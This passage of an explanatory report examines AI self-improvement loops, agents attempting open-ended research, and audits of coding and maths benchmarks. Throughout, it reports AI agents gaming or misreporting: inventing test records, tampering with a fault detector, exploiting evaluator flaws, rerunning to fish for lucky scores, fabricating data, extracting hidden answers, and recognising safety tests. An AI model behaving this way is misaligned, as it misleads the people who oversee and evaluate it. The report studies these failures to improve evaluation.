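The most convincing result is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as well as the agent evolved on Polyglot, without having used Polyglot during its development. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well to SWE-bench. If both agents in the last row ran on 200 tasks, one solved nine more than the other, a difference that could be luck unless they mostly solved the same tasks.

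The system's changes were ordinary software engineering. It gave the agent a tool that shows selected lines of a file and replaces specific passages, instead of handling whole files. It also had the agent make several attempts at a task, taking earlier ones into account, and use another model to pick the best. The starting agent could already run any command, so these changes probably made solutions easier to find rather than making new ones possible, a distinction Lu draws. Several attempts also use more compute than one, which the benchmark score doesn't count.

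To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. Another version kept no archive of earlier agents and built every change on the latest working one, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both.

The first comparison suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving themselves, which is evidence of recursion. But one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That is about $275 for each of the 80 new agents. Few groups can afford to repeat such comparisons often enough to rule out luck.

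The archive may not be essential, since the Self-Improving Coding Agent reported a roughly similar gain with a simpler search. Zhang and colleagues describe this system as a hill climber, meaning that it looks for immediate gains and doesn't explore in an open-ended way. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), its reported score rose from 17% to 53% on a random part of SWE-bench Verified. The two systems did not use the same tasks, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

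The loop's best agent performed about as well on SWE-bench as the leading open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones. This shows that the loop could recover much of what engineers already knew how to do, but not that it could go further. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would.

### Newer loops and who writes their checks

AIDE² has a stricter gate. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, it keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. The proposer never sees the evaluation tasks, although repeated verdicts still reveal some information about them. The paper itself is about scoring code edits before they run, which could save much of the cost of testing, but the score then predicts how an edit will perform instead of measuring it.

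Some newer systems also do not assume that the agent with the best coding score is the best parent. One described in the same paper, by Lai and colleagues, estimates an agent's promise from the results of its descendants. This estimate is closer to what a recursive loop needs, but it takes longer to obtain because the descendants must first be created and tested.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compared its system with an earlier one, HGM. Both started from the same agent, built on a small Qwen model, and had the same budget of 200 evaluations. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM's best agent 77.9% and the new system's best 93.2%, about nine tasks more than HGM's. The agents evolved on these same tasks, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. The starting agent scored far higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent, most likely because of the newer model.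 Scores from different years therefore can't show which loop is better at improving agents.

These loops leave the evaluator unchanged, but in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, agents and their evaluators evolve together. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) presents this as a way for each to improve the other, but describes the work as preliminary and in need of longer searches. The survey by Chen and colleagues finds few closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluators, and locates the greatest safety risks there. If the evaluator changes between rounds, a higher score may mean a better agent or an easier test, and researchers need a fixed outside test to tell which.

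Two loops described earlier, Karpathy's *autoresearch* and Anthropic's code-speed task, also have evaluators written by people, but they test different things. *Autoresearch* scores so many experiments on the same held-out text that the text soon stops being strictly unseen. It also limits training to five minutes, and a change that helps a model learn quickly at the start may not help in a run of several weeks. Someone has to confirm the overnight gains with longer training and fresh text.

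In Anthropic's task, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold while the method of checking the code stayed the same. This is good evidence against a simple version of the bottleneck argument. When an adequate check is easy to run, a better proposer can make far more progress without a better check. But the task doesn't test whether the same optimizations help with other code. When a result from Anthropic's safety-research agents was tested in a similar way at production scale, it did not transfer cleanly.

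### When the score rises and the system does not improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine also showed how a loop can mislead its operators. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent sometimes invented records of tests it had not run. The agent later treated these records as real and concluded that its changes had passed.

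The researchers then wrote a score for this fault and asked the system to raise its score. Many of the resulting agents addressed the problem. Others scored well by interfering with the detection, against explicit instructions, and left the fault in place. The score did not reveal this. Sakana AI found out because the archive records every change, a safeguard that depended on people reading those changes.

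A system should not be able to edit the evidence its gate uses. AlphaEvolve's markers keep the evaluation function outside the code it may change. This separation is necessary but not enough, because a candidate can still exploit a mistake in an evaluator it cannot edit.

This happened with the same company's AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. In February 2025 the company announced that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Outside users soon found that some of the claimed speedups were not real. The company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. It strengthened the evaluation and said it would revise the paper and its results.

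Speed is a risky score because a program that skips part of its work will be faster, so a correctness check has to catch the omission. Google's tiling rule avoided this risk because no candidate could change the result of the calculation. Anthropic's code-speed task lacks that protection and relies on its correctness checks, so an unusually large speedup is a good reason to inspect those checks before accepting the result.

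### Whether checkability decides where loops close

The successes so far come from areas where somebody could write an automatic score. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a general law from this pattern, that checkability, not model capability, determines where improvement loops close. Their system, MetaRSI, can change a model's data, harness or weights but not its evaluator. They tested it on coding and on science questions with fixed answers, which are among the easiest areas to check.

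Their evidence for the law comes partly from a survey of 45 self-improving systems. In 69% of them, the loop's target was something a machine could check, such as a set of tests, an answer key or a numerical objective. Ten of the other 14 were in games with simulated worlds.

Tan and colleagues' more detailed evidence is their count of loops on the five-rung ladder described earlier. They assigned each domain a rung based on how a benchmark of practical work in that domain checks results. They measured capability by models' accuracy on exam-style questions, which was available for only 17 of the domains. The correlations with the number of loops were as follows.

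| Compared with the number of loops | Domains | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of checking | 22 | −0.75 | below 0.001 |
| Capability | 17 | +0.64 | 0.006 |
| Difficulty of checking, with capability held constant | 17 | −0.67 | 0.005 |
| Capability, with difficulty of checking held constant | 17 | +0.45 | 0.08 |

Capability may still matter, despite the result in the last row. With 17 domains, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to +0.77 for that correlation, and about −0.88 to −0.26 for the one with difficulty of checking. Ignoring sign, the two ranges overlap heavily, so the data are not enough to conclude that checkability matters more than capability, let alone that only checkability matters.

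The effects of capability and difficulty of checking are also hard to separate. The reported figures imply a correlation of about −0.5 between the two, so models tend to be weaker in domains that are harder to check. The few domains that break this pattern therefore have a large influence on the result.

Using exam scores to measure capability makes the problem worse. On six pairs of benchmarks, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work than on exam-style questions, and Tan and colleagues treat the exam scores as an upper bound. If exam scores are a poor measure of practical ability, holding them constant removes only part of that ability's effect, and the rest may look like an effect of the difficulty of checking.

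The loops in the count aren't independent observations either. Researchers copy successful designs and reuse popular benchmarks, so one early success in coding can lead to many later loops there. The correlation also depends on how one divides the subjects, and could change if one counted several kinds of programming as a single domain or split biology into several.

The count's later expansion, in August 2026, from 22 loops in 18 domains to 55 loops in 22 domains is more informative. None of the 33 new loops was above the second rung, and the eight domains without a loop still had none. The pattern therefore held when the data more than doubled, although the same researchers did the rating, and habits in the field could also explain the pattern.

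Individual domains support a more modest claim better than the correlations do, namely that high exam scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for a closed loop. Robotic manipulation had a capability score of only 12.8 and single-cell genomics 52.8, yet both had at least one closed loop. Economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy scored between 67.8 and 80.8, but together they had only one, a narrow loop for classifying criminal charges.

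The loop in the legal domain also suggests a better test of the proposed law. Classifying charges can have an answer key, unlike most legal work. Researchers could build automatic checks for similar parts of other expert domains and see whether loops then appear with the same models. If they do, that would be much stronger evidence that the missing checks had been the obstacle.

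## Trials of AI agents on open-ended research

Researchers working on an open question have to choose what to test, decide what evidence would answer the question and recognize when an approach has failed. They have no automatic score to improve, and other experts judge whether the result is good. For a while, developers tested AI agents on this kind of work mainly by submitting the agents' papers to peer review.

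### Peer review as a test

In 2025, three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a Sakana AI system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, went through double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why such an acceptance is weak evidence. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance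 of getting at least one accepted.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites an automated system called FARS, which completed 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026 at an average cost of $1,040 each. No conference can find expert reviewers fast enough to keep up with that output.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the authors' findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

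They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about the characters a language model can take on and how far developers can control them. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when the data they are used on has shifted from their training data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of API credit to pay for its own use, separate credit for graphics processors, and full internet access. The team extended the deadline from five days to six, worked around a fault in the harness, and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

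The agents did the rest of the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
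| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but tested them badly. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results with the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, relying mainly on artificial shifts in the data. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

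A negative result from a test with low statistical power is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Both agents could have afforded better tests, since they finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

The work had some value. For example, the Personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which the team considered potentially interesting. But both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

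### How the agents used criticism

Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. This AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults as the human graders. For example, both objected that the Personas agent had picked its personality traits by hand and that the TabPFN agent had drawn a general conclusion from a few failed attempts.

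The AI reviewer listed these serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not redesign the experiments. They also had access to outside reviewing tools, the most lenient of which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

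The AI reviewer was more lenient than the human graders, mostly returning "Weak Reject" where they gave "Reject" and "Strong Reject". Because both papers were poor, its record doesn't show whether it can recognize a good one, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. A natural next test would be to give the same AI reviewer the original authors' papers on the two questions.

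### What two cases can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the trial, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. If that were the true success rate, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Even at a 77% success rate, both would fail about 5% of the time.

The logs are more informative than the count because they show how each paper went wrong, and the same faults appear in both. To test whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent went through its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying different hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real data set with a shift, which was an improvement on the first attempt, but its experiments were again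 too small and it contributed nothing new. This is the team's own assessment, not a scored review like those of the Opus papers.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for thinking that imminent runaway self-improvement is unlikely, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Each agent also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. The agents had six days, much less time than the original authors spent, but agents that stopped with money and hours left would probably not have used more time well.

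Two papers also cannot show how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. A laboratory might get most of its gains from raising well-defined scores, in which case the agents' engineering would matter more than their failure to write a good paper.

### Trying to match a human discovery

InnovationEval, from the research organization Epoch AI, replaces the expert's judgement with a measured comparison. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe its first task, in which an agent had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing method. Epoch then compared the gain with the gain from a human invention the agent had never seen.

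The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). When a model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, it usually gets only a single score for each attempt, even though a failed program often produces an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which turns such messages into a more detailed training signal by using the model as its own teacher.

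GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, they may explain part of Fable 5's failure.

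Both agents reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agents submitted the best result for each data set, which inflates a score more than choosing one lucky run. Suppose ten runs are equally good and their results on five data sets vary independently. Choosing the run with the best average inflates that average by about 0.7 standard deviations of the noise on a single data set, while choosing the best run for each data set inflates it by about 1.5.

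The agents' own records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or were not new.

Epoch also tested two models from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave negative results. In a further test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

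This is one task, and SDPO is a demanding comparison. It became a paper because it worked, and most researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not find anything as good. A fairer baseline would be the average result of researchers working on the same task with the same budget. This objection applies less to the runs where agents already knew about SDPO, since they did not have to discover anything.

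A later benchmark, FrontierML, had a similar outcome. Agents have 12 hours and access to Nvidia H100 chips to design their own experiments and metrics for machine-learning research. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models tested on its 25 challenges fell below the target.

### Reports that do not match the work

An agent that reports its failures is much easier to check than one that hides them. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in the final papers by Opus 4.8. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. Sol also reported its negative result honestly in their trial, although it inflated its results in Epoch's. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own documentation as acknowledging instances of the model "fabricating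 research results". Reporting may have differed between the two trials because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number, while the others had to satisfy a reviewer.

Yang and colleagues tested agents' honesty with 33 tasks that no agent could complete honestly. One task was to analyse readings from industrial sensors, but the data file contained only column headings. The right response was to stop and explain why. Seven models each attempted every task, giving 231 runs. Human annotators found misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%) and unsound work that fell short of misconduct in another 43. The paper's main figure of 34.2% combines the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct on one task and Kimi 2.5 Pro on 12. These rates don't estimate how often misconduct happens in ordinary research, because every task was designed to be impossible to complete honestly.

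In an experiment on the three tasks with missing data, Yang and colleagues compared the usual instructions, which forbade the agent to stop or report failure, with a version that left out this pressure.

| Outcome in 63 runs | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the report with invented data | 36 | 35 |
| Did so without disclosing it | 13 | 2 |

The pressure made agents much more likely to hide invented data, but had almost no effect on how often they invented it. (The counts contradict the paper's claim that every model invented data in all three tasks.) A developer can therefore get more honest reports by changing the instructions, but still needs a check that rejects conclusions based on invented data.

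False numbers in agents' papers are often real results that the agent has mislabelled. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents wrote papers on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run.

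A check that only searches the files for a number would accept 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The researchers built a program that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right source. Human annotators found that 78 of the 85 claims it certified were traceable. However, it certified only 23% of all the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so it is useful for confirming numbers but not for rejecting them. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

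Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second AI judge, built on a different company's model, grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions. It passed twice as many as the first judge did. The exact pass rate of 21 in 135 therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge, though most of the papers may well have serious faults.

### What AI reviewers miss

A polished paper can hide faults in the work behind it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) discusses an audit by Luo and colleagues of papers from two AI research systems. Auditors that saw only the manuscript were right about hidden faults 53.7% of the time, on a balanced data set where guessing would have been right about half the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when auditors also had records of the work.

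AI reviewers are also easy to fool on purpose. In the BadScientist experiment, they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in some adversarial set-ups. In another study, changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content changed its review scores. The AI reviewer's steady rejections in the shadow evaluations are therefore less reassuring, because those agents were not trying to deceive it. An agent trained to satisfy such a reviewer might learn to write more persuasively without doing better research.

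Access to the records doesn't completely solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tried to replace their human annotators with a language model, but it was less than 85% accurate even with a checklist for each task and the full record of the run.

Thorough checking takes people a lot of time. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the team that ran the shadow evaluations, the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. The agents had used less than $1,500 of API credit on each of the two papers. An ordinary review would take less time, since the team was also investigating why the agents failed. But Owen and Bye also found that they could not accept any of the agents' results without checking them.

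### Poor judgement or poor production

The agents may have failed because they could not tell good work from bad, or because they could not produce good work even when they correctly identified their own as poor. Better checking would directly address only the first problem.

Several observations point to poor judgement. The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped promising ideas after weak tests, trusted the most lenient reviewer and treated fatal criticisms as minor. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, an idea known to work, because its own experiments were negative. The SDPO case is ambiguous because the negative results could also have come from a mistake in the agent's implementation, which would be a failure of production rather than judgement.

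The evidence that the agents were poor at producing good work is at least as strong. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewer told both agents that their drafts were not good enough and named the main faults. Neither agent came up with a better design, though both had plenty of credit left. Astra's attempt and Fable 5's attempt with the paper in hand also fell short, even though these agents did not have to work out which idea was good.

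In other cases, an agent identified a problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 had identified that its reruns were not real improvements. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a company set its advertising budget according to the previous month's sales, which made it hard to tell whether advertising raised sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified this problem and considered a remedy, but then used a simpler method that did not solve it and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Better judgement might not have changed the model's behavior, but an independent gate could have blocked the report.

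In the shadow evaluations, poor judgement seems to have done most of its harm early, when the agents gave up their best ideas. Later, the AI reviewer's verdict was right, but the agents had no better ideas. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this failure a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a first idea. It resembles a failure to notice that a question is no longer worth pursuing, which is a part of choosing a research direction that Chen and colleagues do not count as verification.

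An experiment could separate the two explanations by supplying the missing judgement. The original authors could review the agent's plans and first results on the second day, while most of the time and money remains, and tell it which ideas it had dropped too soon. If the agent then wrote an acceptable paper, poor judgement would have been the main obstacle. If it still failed, a better reviewer would keep the laboratory from using bad research but would not enable the agent to produce good research.

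## Audits of the benchmarks on which improvement is measured

When a task is scored automatically, no one has to review each result, but someone still has to verify that the scoring is right. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the history of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without having seen the answer key. Companies have stopped reporting the results.

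When scores level off, either the models have stopped improving or the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. The scores alone don't show which, so someone has to audit the tasks.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a curated version of SWE-bench, the benchmark the Darwin Gödel Machine used to evolve its agents. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. The model's fix passes if it satisfies the tests written for the original fix and breaks nothing that worked before. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500.

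By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks seriously flawed:

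- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution with a differently named function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

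These 138 tasks were drawn from those that models failed, so they are not a random sample. Tests that reject correct code make models fail, so an audit of failures will find many of them. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the full 500 even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10%. An audit of failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

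Flawed tasks can make comparisons between models unfair, not just less precise, if some models solve them and others don't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for knowledge of the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. Some of the material was therefore in the models' training data, but the probe didn't measure how much this raised their scores. An improvement loop that selects models by their scores on such a benchmark may favor those that recall old software projects better.

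### A replacement withdrawn after five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, then retracted the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the second found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share may be higher.

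A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other main problems, such as hidden requirements that a model has to guess or remember.

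The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not name another replacement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding-agent index in June.

### Errors that expert reviewers missed

Mathematicians wrote the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath specifically for the benchmark, other mathematicians reviewed them, and most remain unpublished. Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

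In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, which is 42% of the original 350. Among the 50 hardest problems, 19 needed correction or removal.

Reviewing a random subsample was sounder than selecting failures, as OpenAI did, but the resulting estimate was far too low. If the subsample was typical, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight. Reviewing more problems in the same way would have reduced the estimate's sampling error but not its bias.

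A wrong answer key usually makes a strong model look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two faulty problems discovered while Epoch was testing GPT-5.2 Pro, which deserved credit for both. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which could have inflated its models' scores. Epoch found no sign of this, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the problems withheld from OpenAI and only 18% of the others.

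### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A sound test still measures only part of what people want from software. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which contributions a project accepts. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for up to 95 tasks, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years ago. They were not told who had written each patch.

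The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores (standard error 2.7), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

The adjustment depends on only 47 patches. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests in somewhat under 60% of attempts and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. The usual margin of error for 47 patches puts the true acceptance rate for human patches between 55 and 81%. The gap remains across that range, but its size varies from about 16 to 30 points.

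METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When METR checked this on 27 tasks, maintainers did so on all but one. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, since a patch that fails a flawed test can also be wrong or badly written. With only 27 tasks, however, the true share of wrongly failed patches could be near 20%.

For self-improvement, it matters more whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the trend may not exist. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after criticism. METR therefore claims only that the test score overstates how useful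 agents are without feedback, not that they are unable to write acceptable patches.

### One model with two scores

A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. For example, a model might score 60% in a standard harness and 95% in one its developer designed to manage what it keeps in working memory.

Both scores would be valid. The higher one better shows what a customer with the developer's tools can get, and the lower one is fairer for comparing the model with others in the standard harness. But a laboratory that compared the 95% with an older model's score in the standard harness would wrongly credit the new model with 35 points that came from the harness. Improvement loops often change the harness, so their operators have to rerun the old version in the new one to find out which part improved.

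### How METR's time horizon reached its ceiling

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure with no fixed maximum. It rates a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

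METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, which can be written as

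chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not agents, which usually finish much faster. The people timed are new to the task, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to a day's work by an experienced employee.

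To locate h, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, a progress report from METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. According to The Decoder, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

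The available tasks barely separate two models even when one is twice as good as the other by METR's measure. Suppose two models have horizons of 16 and 32 hours, and each succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-seventh as long as its horizon. On eight-hour tasks, the first would succeed 62% of the time and the second 73%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, telling these rates apart takes about 290 tasks per model, although pairing would reduce the number.

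Cheating made the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain, because the result depends on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness.

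| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the independent test depended partly on the developer's own measurements.

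A steady doubling time for the horizon does not by itself mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

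### When a model recognizes a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations but recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will observe misbehavior in only 2% of tests. Selecting the model with the lower observed rate would favor this one over a model that misbehaves 4% of the time and recognizes no tests. Repeated selection could make models better at recognizing tests but less safe.

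METR's *Notes* summarize a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. Telling a test from real use is harder, so the study doesn't establish that models can do that reliably.

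METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behavior was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect. If later models showed much less of it, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to hide it.

### Why each new benchmark costs more

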